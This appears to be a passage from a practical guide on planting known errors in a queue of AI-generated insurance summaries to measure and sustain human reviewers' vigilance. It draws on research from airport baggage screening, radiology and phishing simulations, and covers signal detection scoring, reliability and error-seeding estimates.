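| Test | Easy errors missed | Hard errors missed | All errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
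| January | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18% |
| June, reviewers no better | 2 of 20 (10%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 42% |
| June, reviewers better | 1 of 20 (5%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 33% |

If the reviewers have not changed, the failure rate more than doubles only because the manager planted more hard errors. In the last row, they have improved on both kinds of error, but the overall rate is still much higher than January's. To make the two months comparable, the manager can keep the mix fixed or apply January's mix to June's results. With 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, the improved reviewers would have missed 4 easy errors and 8 hard ones, a failure rate of 12%. The manager should also report the two kinds separately, since an average of 18% doesn't show that half of the hard errors get through.

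### What a planted AI output needs

The planted errors should be kinds that the AI has actually made. If it often confuses two dates but has never invented an injury, the planted items should contain confused dates. An organisation can collect examples of real errors from reviewers' flags, customers' complaints and corrections made after approval. These sources include only the errors that somebody found, which are probably the easier ones. To find the others, two experienced people could slowly check a random sample of approved outputs against every source document.

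Each item also needs a difficulty grade. The Phish Scale's two judgements suit this task fairly well, since a rater can count the signs of an error and judge how closely the output matches what the reviewer expects to see. These grades are predictions, so a few experienced reviewers who will not take the test should try the items first. If nearly all of them catch an error graded hard, the grade is wrong.

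The same trial shows whether a careful reviewer can catch the error. The people who try the items should have only the documents and tools that reviewers normally have. If they can't find an error even with plenty of time, missing it should not count against a reviewer. The error may still be worth reporting, because real errors of that kind are presumably getting through. The remedy is to give reviewers better evidence or add an automatic check. The table shows how this applies to three ordinary errors.

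| Planted error | Evidence the reviewer needs | What the answer key must settle |
|---|---|---|
| A letter to a patient's doctor gives the wrong dose of a drug | The prescription and the patient's record | Whether the dose is really wrong for this patient |
| A report cites a real article for a claim the article does not support | The full article | Whether any passage could fairly support the claim |
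| A coding agent fixes the requested fault and also changes an unrelated file | The request and a list of all changes | Whether the repair required the extra change |

A planted item should differ from an ordinary one only in its error. If planted summaries use a different font, arrive at an odd hour or lack the usual reference number, reviewers will learn to spot those signs, just as shop staff wait for the trigger question. The manager can check for this by giving a mixture of planted and ordinary summaries to someone who can't see the claim forms. If that person picks out the planted ones more often than chance would predict, and not because the errors are absurd, some other sign is revealing them. Making harmless edits to some sound summaries also helps, because signs of editing then don't always mean an error.

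Finally, two people who did not create the item should check the answer key by separately working out the right answer from the source documents. The manager should drop the item if they disagree. They should also read the whole output, because the AI may have made its own mistake elsewhere. The key should also state what counts as a catch. A reviewer who rejects the doctor's letter because of a misspelt name has stopped the wrong dose from going out without noticing it, and the manager needs to record those two facts separately.

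Reviewers will probably talk about the errors that fooled them, as the police in Rajasthan talked about the decoys. This may make a hard item easy within days, so the manager needs several different errors at each grade and should retire an item once the team has discussed it.

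## Choosing how often to plant items

Once the insurance manager has a stock of good planted items, they must decide how many to put in the queue. People miss a larger share of bad items when those items are rare, so planting more might also help reviewers catch real errors. But planted items take up reviewers' time, may lead them to flag more sound summaries, and teach them that most of the errors they find are fake.

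### How rarity affects detection

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images that resembled X-rayed baggage. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Experts show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) demonstrated it in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* with what was in effect a planted test. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists under fictitious names. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a three-hour session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference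 that could be due to chance.

The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference. Still, they had no obvious reason to try harder when no patient's health was at stake. The result also suggests that a few planted items may not solve the problem. The planted cases had roughly tripled the share of cancers in the radiologists' work, yet the radiologists still missed nearly a third of the cancers.

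The rarity of each kind of bad item also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing Airport Scanner, a phone game about baggage screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of an item's frequency raised detection by about the same amount. If that held for insurance summaries, the first few planted errors would improve detection far more than the next few. But players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so they may not have missed them only because they expected them less often.

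### Threshold, discrimination and time

When bad items are rare, people mainly become less willing to flag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people needed stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, with no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. If this is right, a manager who makes bad items more common will get more catches but also more false alarms.

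People also spend less time looking when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which searchers looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that nothing was there. But slowing searchers down did not help in a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, where people who were made to take longer over a difficult search missed just as many targets. The haste may therefore be mostly a symptom of expecting to find nothing.

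Some experts seem to discriminate better when targets are common. The radiologists' results correspond to a d-prime of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the later session. However, whether discrimination appears to improve can depend on the formula. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested 71 professional screeners with threats in an eighth of the images and then in half of them, or the other way round. The screeners made more catches and more false alarms when threats were common. By the usual formula for d-prime, they discriminated better when threats were rare, but Buser considers this implausible because they also worked faster then. That formula assumes that bad items vary in suspiciousness as much as sound ones do. Threats in baggage seem to vary more, and once Buser allowed for this, the change looked like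 a shift in threshold.

The effect of rarity depends on feedback. When people learn after every item whether they were right, a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches them to expect nothing, and they need stronger evidence before they report a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that without feedback, rarity can have little effect or even make people more willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who hardly ever find a target may become less sure what one looks like, and so accept more doubtful cases.

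Reviewers of AI output seldom learn whether they were right to approve something, so experiments that give constant feedback may exaggerate how much these reviewers miss. But radiologists don't get immediate feedback on most of their decisions either, and they still missed far more cancers in the clinic. The insurance manager should therefore measure the size of the effect rather than assume it.

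### Adding more bad items in the laboratory

The best-known remedy comes from the same 2007 study. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), people searched 1,000 images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interrupted this work with ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and people got feedback on them. People missed no larger a share of targets between bursts than during them. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without one stayed about the same.

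This worked, but required 400 extra images to improve the search for 20 targets. At the insurance reviewer's pace of 2.4 minutes a summary, 400 extra summaries would take two working days.

Wolfe's group later tried a burst on trained airport screeners, and Evans and colleagues tried one on specialists who look for cervical cancer. In both studies, people flagged items more readily during the burst and afterwards. Unlike the 2007 volunteers, they also got better at telling targets from everything else. The experts may have gained more because the rarity of targets had already made them worse at this.

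The effect does not last long without repetition. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin images, found that the rate of disease in one block affected people's decisions in the next. But Chen and Howe cite evidence that the benefit of a burst fades over a few dozen images, and the insurance reviewer reviews that many summaries in a morning.

Adding common targets of one kind may not help people find rare targets of another. In the 2007 study, people found more of the rare tools when another tool appeared often, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help them detect a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting false dates may therefore not make the insurance manager's reviewers better at noticing invented injuries.

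Chen and Howe tested steady planting as an alternative to bursts. In Australian breast screening, two people read each mammogram independently and a third settles disagreements. The researchers wondered whether it would be better for one person to read each image and use the time saved to read planted images. In their laboratory version, volunteers looked for a rotated T. Every planted image contained one, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew about the planting and its purpose, because the researchers thought radiologists in a real clinic would be impossible to deceive.

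With planting, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Their catch rate on the ordinary images probably rose, but so did their false alarm rate. In a second experiment, with blurred discs that looked more like tumours, catches and false alarms also rose, while discrimination stayed about the same. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest gain in discrimination. Chen and Howe nevertheless decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. An organisation with time for many planted items should consider using that time for a second reviewer instead.

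### Fake weapons at the airport

The idea of adding artificial signals is older than airport screening. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) traces research on vigilance, or sustained attention, to Mackworth's 1948 study of radar operators in the Royal Air Force. The operators watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional jumps. After 10 to 15 minutes they began to miss more of the jumps, but short breaks restored their performance. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar operators and factory inspectors.

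Screening bags differs from watching that pointer because an X-ray image, like an insurance summary, stays on the screen until the person decides. In the classic experiments, a signal lasted a second or two at most, so someone who looked away missed it. In Buser's laboratory study, one group of screeners worked for an hour without a break and another rested for 10 minutes after every 20. Both groups told threats from harmless items as well at the end as at the beginning. When threats were rare, however, screeners became less willing to flag items after the first 20 minutes. In a four-month study at an airport, screeners' catch rate fell during a session only when they were viewing many images per minute. This suggests that the insurance manager should worry more about the pace of review than the length of a session.

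Airports apply Broadbent's idea through threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. According to Buser, airports typically use it on 1% to 4% of bags. The software reveals a planted threat as soon as the screener has decided, whether or not the screener caught it.

Little direct evidence shows that the software makes screeners better at finding real weapons. At one European airport where 2.9% of images contained a planted threat, screeners caught a growing share of these threats over four years. They may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images. Buser recommends replacing about a tenth of the images every year to prevent such recognition. Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in covert tests with real prohibited items. This suggests that the software can identify good screeners, but it doesn't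 show that the software improves their performance.

Neither of Buser's airport studies compared checkpoints that use the software with similar ones that don't, which would be the most useful comparison. Such a trial would be hard to arrange, because many countries require airports to use the software. The laboratory experiments don't fill this gap, because they used far higher rates. Targets appeared in half of the images in a burst and in 44% of Chen and Howe's images. Planting threats in 3% of an airport's bags still counts as low prevalence in the laboratory studies.

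Unrealistic images could also weaken the effect. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged that 34% of planted images had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Someone who learns to spot badly inserted images may not get better at spotting guns. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners and found that threats lying at an unnatural angle were easier to catch. But they estimated that removing this flaw would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so most catches probably do not depend on the flaw.

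### Rare and common phishing emails

Phishing emails are closer to AI output, because people have to read them and judge whether they make sense. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave each person 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1% of emails, and accuracy again followed a logarithmic curve.

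As an automatic filter improves, fewer attacks reach people, and people become more likely to miss the ones that do. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox". The same could happen to reviewers as AI systems make fewer mistakes. The better system can still be safer overall, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. If an AI makes 15 errors in 1,000 summaries and the reviewer catches 75% of them, about four get through. If a newer system makes one error in 1,000 summaries and the reviewer has only a 50% chance of catching it, an average of half an error gets through.

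In *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024) tested whether people get better at spotting phishing emails when they train on a higher share of them. They ran two experiments, each with about 300 online participants. Participants judged 40 emails during training, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. The researchers compared participants' judgments before and after training.

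The share of phishing emails in training changed how willing people were to call an email phishing. After training with 25% phishing, they were slightly less willing. After training with 50% or 75%, they were more willing, so they caught more phishing emails but also raised more false alarms. They also became more confident in their answers, although the extra phishing emails had not made them any better at telling phishing from legitimate emails.

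People lost a point for each wrong answer in one of the experiments but not in the other. The penalty had no significant effect on discrimination or threshold. This is not very surprising, since people lost the same amount for missing a phishing email as for raising a false alarm, and so had no reason to prefer one mistake to the other. The result may not apply to a company that punishes only misses, because its staff could avoid punishment by flagging almost everything.

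### Two kinds of fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention after too many warnings or suspicious items that did not matter. For example, a doctor may start dismissing warnings from prescribing software without reading them because so many are about harmless drug combinations. In a programme of planted tests, two groups can develop alert fatigue, for different reasons.

Reviewers can tire of the tests. Each planted item takes time, and someone who has already found ten fake errors in a week may stop caring about the next one. How quickly reviewers tire probably depends on how often they are tested. Staff at UC San Diego Health, who got about one fake email a month, showed no sign of tiring of the lessons. The people who tested Claude Code faced dozens of permission requests in a session and refused a dangerous one much less often after the first 50. Most of those requests were routine,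 though, not tests.

The people who investigate flags can tire of false reports. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) covers 50,000 emails that staff at a large bank had reported as suspicious. Only 26.1% were malicious, while 34.8% were harmless and 23.4% were the bank's own simulations. Most of the rest posed no direct threat, but staff were still right to avoid them. The outside company that assessed the reports therefore handled more than two harmless or simulated emails for each malicious one.

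Doing and colleagues also saw signs that training and simulations led staff to report more harmless emails. They compared reports over time without a control group, so something else may have caused the increase, but we would expect one if simulations lower people's threshold for reporting. Mistaken reports also create work for the people who make them, because the bank's system moves a reported email to the deleted folder. If the email is genuine, the employee has to retrieve it and catch up on whatever it asked for.

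These two problems need different remedies. If reviewers speed up and miss more of every kind of error during weeks of heavy planting, the manager should plant fewer items or reduce the quota. If investigators start closing flags without looking into them, planting fewer items will help only if the planted items caused the extra false alarms. Otherwise, the reviewers may need better evidence or clearer rules about what to flag. False alarms can also discourage reviewers. Someone whose last 20 flags all came back marked "no error" may hesitate to flag the next error they suspect. It helps to answer flags quickly and politely, and to tell reviewers which kinds of false alarm the company is happy to accept.

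### What twenty planted errors do to the queue

Suppose the insurer buys a better AI system that gets one summary in 1,000 wrong, so each reviewer sees about one real error a week. If the manager adds 20 summaries with planted errors a week, the reviewer sees 21 bad summaries among 1,020, and only one of the 21, or about 5%, contains a real error. The table shows other rates, assuming each summary takes 2.4 minutes to review.

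| Planted errors added to 1,000 summaries | Share of all summaries that are bad | Share of bad summaries that are real | Extra reading time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100% | None |
| 5 | 0.6% | 17% | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 2.1% | 5% | 48 minutes |
| 100 | 9.2% | 1% | 4 hours |

Even with 100 planted errors a week, bad summaries are much rarer than targets were in the laboratory bursts. At that rate, 99% of the bad summaries are planted, and the reviewer spends half a day a week on them.

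Suppose, generously, that planting 20 summaries raises the catch rate for real errors from 60% to 75%, and that the false alarm rate rises from 3% to 5%. With one real error a week, the company catches an extra one about every seven weeks. Meanwhile, the reviewer spends 48 minutes a week reading planted summaries, and somebody spends another 100 minutes clearing up 20 more false alarms at five minutes each. Catching each extra error takes about 16 hours of work, which would be worthwhile only for a very serious kind of error.

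If the AI made ten errors in 1,000 summaries and the improvement were the same, each extra catch would take less than two hours. But reviewers who already see ten errors a week may gain less from seeing more. So planting takes the least time per extra catch when errors are common, even though reviewers need it most when errors are rare. For very rare errors, the manager should first find out whether an automatic check or a second reader for the most expensive claims would help more.

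### When a suspicious item is usually a test

A reviewer who finds a wrong date in this queue would be right to assume it is probably a test. This need not matter if the reviewer only has to press "flag" and does so, because the company then stops a real error just as surely as a planted one.

Expecting a test becomes dangerous when a real error calls for more than flagging the summary. The reviewer may need to phone the claimant, stop a payment or warn colleagues that the AI is confusing two dates. Someone who expects a test, as one employee in the second ETH phishing trial always did, may flag the summary and do none of this. Someone in a hurry may even approve the summary, assuming the manager will stop it anyway.

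As a safeguard, airport software and the mammogram study both revealed the test as soon as the person flagged it. A screener who flags a bag and sees no message about a planted image knows that the suspicion concerns a real passenger. The radiologists learned that a case was fake when they tried to enter an abnormal report, before anyone could call a patient in. The insurer's software could do the same by showing "this was a test" within a second of the flag. Investigators would then never see the planted errors, and every flag without that message would need a full response. With 20 planted errors per reviewer each week and a catch rate of 75%, this would save investigators 15 pointless investigations per reviewer each week.

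Reviewers who are told about each test immediately also learn how often tests happen. If the manager plants exactly one error each morning, a reviewer who has found it can relax until the next day. To prevent this, the software should give every summary the same small chance of being replaced by or followed by a planted one, regardless of earlier tests, so that finding one test doesn't help the reviewer predict the next. With a chance of 2%, a reviewer who handles 200 summaries a day would go without a test on less than 2% of days. With a chance of 0.5%, that would happen on about 37% of days.

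### Setting the rate and changing it

If the manager only wants to know how many errors get through, they should plant items as rarely as the measurement allows, because frequent planting would make the review look more effective than it is. Collecting enough answers then takes longer, but the manager can combine results from several weeks and many reviewers.

Planting items to keep reviewers attentive needs a higher rate, and no study shows what that rate should be for AI output. The airports' 1% to 4% is a reasonable place to start, mainly because thousands of screeners work with it, though no one has shown it to be best. The manager should first estimate the AI's real error rate from a slow check of approved summaries, because the case for planting depends on how rare errors are. The manager should also take the planted items out of the day's quota.

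A company with 100 reviewers can then compare two rates. For a month, a random half of the reviewers get 5 planted errors per 1,000 summaries and the other half get 25. The manager draws 5 errors per 1,000 summaries for each group from the same pool and compares the share of these that each group catches. The second group's other 20 are there only to make errors more common, so the manager doesn't count them. After a month the groups swap rates, and the manager leaves out the first few days after the swap, when the old rate may still affect people's decisions.

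At 1,000 summaries a week, each half of the department would answer about 1,000 measuring errors in four weeks, which is comfortably enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points. A team of five would answer only about 100 in total in that time. It could detect only a very large difference, so it should probably choose a low rate and keep it.

The manager should compare catches, false alarms and reading time. If catches rise and false alarms barely change, the higher rate is worth keeping. If both rise, the manager has lowered reviewers' threshold for flagging errors and must decide whether the extra catches justify the extra investigations. Telling reviewers to flag anything they are unsure about may achieve the same thing more easily. If catches do not rise, the 20 extra planted errors waste 48 minutes of each reviewer's time a week.

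The rate should also change with the work. A new version of the AI may make fewer errors or different ones, so the old rate may be too low or the planted errors may be of the wrong kind. If missing a certain kind of error would do serious harm, the manager can plant more of that kind, since seeing many errors of another kind may not help reviewers catch it. The manager could also start a shift with a short batch, openly labelled as practice, that contains many errors and gives immediate feedback. Ten summaries would take 24 minutes. The laboratory bursts were four times as long and their effect soon faded, so the manager would need to test whether such a small batch helps.

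## Scoring the results

After planting errors for a few months, the insurance manager has a spreadsheet of catches, misses and false alarms. Suppose the reviewers caught 70% of planted errors before a change in the programme and 80% after it, while their false alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%. They may have become better at telling bad summaries from sound ones, or they may just be more willing to flag any summary. Signal detection theory has a formula for measuring each of these changes.

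### Calculating discrimination and threshold

Both formulas use z, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The z of 50% is 0, the z of 84% is about 1 and the z of 16% is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate z.

d-prime = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A reviewer with a d-prime of 0 flags bad and sound items at the same rate, so their flags don't help identify the bad ones. A reviewer with a threshold of 0 misses bad items at the same rate as they wrongly flag sound ones.

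| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% (z = 0.524) | 80% (z = 0.842) |
| False alarm rate | 5% (z = −1.645) | 10% (z = −1.282) |
| d-prime | 2.17 | 2.12 |
| Threshold | 0.56 | 0.22 |

D-prime has stayed near 2.1 and the threshold has dropped, so the reviewers are flagging more readily but are no better at telling errors from correct output. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 5%, d-prime would have risen to 2.49.

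Because threats in baggage seem to vary more in suspiciousness than harmless items do, Buser prefers a measure called d<sub>a</sub> to d-prime:

d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the sound items divided by the spread of the bad ones. Several studies of baggage screening support a value of about 0.6. With that value, the insurer's d<sub>a</sub> rises from 1.83 to 1.95, a slight improvement that d-prime does not show.

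Nobody has established the right value of s for AI summaries, but the manager could estimate it by asking reviewers to rate their suspicion. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, people rated 40 emails from 1 (definitely safe) to 4 (definitely suspicious), and a 3 or 4 for a phishing email counted as a catch. Counting only the 4s would give a second pair of catch and false alarm rates, at a stricter cutoff. If the manager plots several such pairs as z values, with catches on the vertical axis, s is the slope of the line through them.

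The change could also be due to chance. If the manager planted 100 errors in each period, the 95% interval for the change in the catch rate runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 22. Even if each period also included 1,000 sound summaries, the change in d-prime would be uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. So the manager can report no sign of better discrimination, but can't claim that it stayed the same.

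Small samples cause another problem because they can produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items, so that 12 catches out of 12 become 12.5 out of 13, or 96%.

### Finding items that are known to be sound

To calculate a false alarm rate, the manager needs summaries that are known to be sound. Airports have trouble calculating this rate for hand luggage. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) points out that the software records the same "non-TIP alarm" whether a screener flags a harmless bag or finds a real knife. The software for hold luggage can show prepared images of whole bags. In the study, half of those bags were harmless, so the researchers could count false alarms properly.

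The manager can do the same by planting correct summaries that two people have checked. Ideally, each would resemble one of the planted errors. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used this design for a set of emails from an invented company. They wrote most of the emails in pairs, one legitimate and one phishing, on the same subject and in a similar tone. Some legitimate emails have deadlines, links or outside senders, so people can't score well by flagging every email with a link. For the insurer, a pair might be two claims reported months after the accident. One summary would give the correct date and the other the date of the phone call.

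If a test includes no sound items, training that only makes people more suspicious can look successful. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* compared training methods and found that people in every group mistook legitimate emails for phishing. One participant decided that a genuine email from a mayor's office was a scam because it appealed to authority.

Overall accuracy can't replace the two rates. Participants in *Email fraud*, a study of who falls for scams, averaged 68% correct, but someone could get that score by trusting too much or too little. In the insurer's queue, where 2% of summaries are bad, a reviewer who approves everything is 98% accurate.

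### What phishing scores predict

*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) used signal detection theory to separate people's ability to recognise phishing from their willingness to trust an email. Participants in two online experiments said whether an email was phishing, what they would do with it, or both. They behaved cautiously but remained vulnerable because they were not very good at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. Those who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate.

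People also performed differently when judging an email than when deciding what to do with it. The manager should therefore score what reviewers do in the queue and not rely on a quiz where they have to find the mistake.

People who score well on such a test may not do as well in real life. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave a similar test to people who had let researchers monitor their computers over a long period. The scores were unrelated to whether those computers had malicious software or files, or had visited malicious web addresses. Many things besides phishing can infect a computer, so any relationship would have been hard to detect. Still, the manager shouldn't assume that someone who catches planted errors also catches real ones.

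The evidence from airports is more encouraging, because planted threats and covert tests there both measure how well screeners do the same job. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared screeners' results on planted images with 1,184 covert tests in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through in a bag. Screeners whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones, so a score of 90% on planted images does not mean that a screener finds 90% of real weapons.

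### How uncertain one reviewer's score is

Suppose a reviewer catches 21 of 30 planted errors. Their catch rate in the test is 70%, but another 30 errors might have given 60% or 80%. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the underlying rate, and it works better with small numbers than the familiar "plus or minus" formula. If p is the observed rate and n the number of items, the 95% interval is:

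[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

If a reviewer catches 21 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 52% to 83%. The reviewer could be missing anywhere from a sixth to nearly half of such errors.

Reviewers who see few planted errors are even harder to judge. Someone who checks 50 outputs a day, with one planted error per 1,000 outputs, sees about 12 planted errors a year. If they catch 9, the interval for their catch rate is about 47% to 91%, so the manager can't tell whether they miss about half of the errors or about a tenth.

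Rankings make the problem worse by drawing attention to the extremes. If 100 equally good reviewers each have a 70% chance of catching each planted error, and each gets 30 errors, the luckiest will typically catch about 27 and the unluckiest about 15. A manager who compares 90% with 50% will probably come up with a reason for the gap, even though it is due to chance.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If ten reviewers each check the same three errors, the manager has 30 answers but evidence about only three errors. One unusually hard error could lower everyone's score, so the uncertainty about how the team handles errors like these is larger than the formula gives.

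### Can planted threats rank airport screeners?

Psychologists call a score reliable if people would get similar results on another set of items. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in people's scores comes from real differences between them and 20% from chance.

Hofer and Schwaninger estimated the reliability of individual scores for 333 screeners of hand luggage by comparing each person's catch rate on odd and even days. The correlation was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. Comparing successive months gave higher figures, but none above 0.58, and they concluded that the data were not good enough to assess individuals.

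Scores were much more consistent for 74 screeners of hold baggage. The correlation between their scores on odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. Their images were harder, so their scores were more spread out, whereas most of the hand-luggage screeners were catching nearly everything. Each threat also always appeared in the same place in the same bag. In hand luggage, the software put threats at random positions in passengers' own bags, so some screeners got easier images than others.

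Twenty years later, Buser and colleagues had far more data on hand luggage, with about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, accurately described how reliability grows with the number of items:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the present reliability, and k is the number of items in the new test divided by the number in the present one. The table shows the average number of planted threats needed at this airport, and how long two reviewers of AI output would take to see that many planted items. These times assume that reviewers differ from one another as much as the screeners did.

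| Reliability | Suitable for | Planted items needed | Time at 20 a week | Time at 12 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups | 125 | 6 weeks | 10 years |
| 0.8 | Decisions about individuals, at a minimum | 214 | 11 weeks | 18 years |
| 0.9 | Decisions about individuals, ideally | 481 | 24 weeks | 40 years |

By the same formula, a score based on 12 items has a reliability of about 0.18, so more than four fifths of the variation between reviewers' scores would be due to chance.

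At the airport, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 planted threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Screeners were catching more of the threats by then, so their scores were closer together near the top. A reliability of 0.9 in the last half-year would have required 728 threats per screener, more than anyone had seen.

Both teams advise pooling data over a longer period before judging individuals. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest using a large, representative set of threats of varying difficulty, perhaps without the very easiest and hardest.

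Reliability can be low even when each score is precise. If all the reviewers are about equally good, even a long test will rank them badly, because the real differences between them are so small. The manager should use reliability to decide whether a ranking is meaningful, and the Wilson interval to decide whether a reviewer meets a fixed standard.

### Estimating how many real errors remain

Planted errors can also help the manager estimate how many real errors nobody has found. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested this method, called error seeding, for software in the early 1970s. Someone adds errors to a program, and a tester who doesn't know where they are looks for errors of any kind. If the tester finds most of the planted errors, they have probably found most of the real ones too.

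Suppose the manager plants 40 errors in a batch of summaries, and the reviewers find 30 of them along with 6 real ones.

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found = 6 ÷ (30/40) = 8

The reviewers have apparently missed only 2 real errors, but this assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If reviewers catch real errors only half as often, 37.5% of the time instead of 75%, the same results give an estimated total of 6 ÷ 0.375 = 16 real errors, of which they missed 10.

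Chance adds more uncertainty. After catching 30 of 40 planted errors, the reviewers have a catch rate with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. That alone puts the total number of real errors anywhere from 7 to 10. The range is even wider because the reviewers might easily have found 5 or 7 real errors instead of 6.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report prepared for the US Air Force, explains that Mills's idea came from counting wild animals. Biologists tag some fish and release them, then see how many of the next catch have tags. The report also describes M. Hyman's proposal for a version without planted errors, in which two people search the same program independently. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25 and they have 6 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 25 ÷ 6, or about 83. With 5 in common it would be 100, and with 4 it would be 125, so a single shared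 error can change the estimate considerably.

This version suits an insurer that already has two people read its most expensive claims. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, because both people find the easy ones and their lists overlap too much. If the two people search in different ways, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises an experiment that tested the assumptions behind Mills's method. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran before the error made it fail. Planted and real errors were about equally hard to find overall, but errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty. Occasionally a planted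 error corrected a real one. So planted errors can be realistic on average, but the manager can't assume that all wrong dates are equally hard to notice.

The manager's slow check of approved summaries for real errors can also show whether planted errors are easier to catch. Suppose the reviewers approved 4,000 summaries while finding those 6 real errors, and a slow check of 1,000 of the approved summaries finds 2 more. That suggests about 8 missed errors among the 4,000 and 14 in total, which is much closer to 16 than to 8. Two errors are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are reason enough not to tell the board that only 2 got through.

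### Known-answer questions for data labellers

AI companies have a similar problem with the people who label their training data. A typical task is to read two chatbot answers and choose the better one. The company can't see how carefully someone reads, so it may mix in "golden questions" whose answers it already knows.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a labeller's effort with a simple model. The labeller judges a share θ of the questions properly and flips a coin for the rest. On questions with one clearly right answer, their expected score is:

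θ + ½ × (1 − θ)

Someone who scores 80% is therefore probably reading about 60% of the questions. But if only 60% of careful people prefer the first answer to a question, a careful labeller agrees with the majority 60% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%, so the question hardly distinguishes them. This is why golden questions need answers that careful people would almost always agree on.

Golden questions must also look like ordinary ones. Surveys often use instructed checks, such as "choose 'strongly agree' to show that you are reading", which are easy to recognise. A labeller who spots these checks can answer them carefully and guess the rest. In experiments with paid participants, Liu and colleagues found that their golden questions revealed people's behaviour better than instructed checks did.

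Even well-disguised questions become recognisable if the company reuses them. Checked answers are expensive, so a company may keep only a small stock of questions, and someone who sees the same pair of chatbot answers twice can guess that it's a test. Feedback makes this easier by confirming which questions were tests. The manager can check for this problem by comparing catch rates on new planted errors with those on errors of similar difficulty that have been in use for months. If reviewers catch far more of the old ones, they have probably learned to recognise those errors rather than become better at reviewing.

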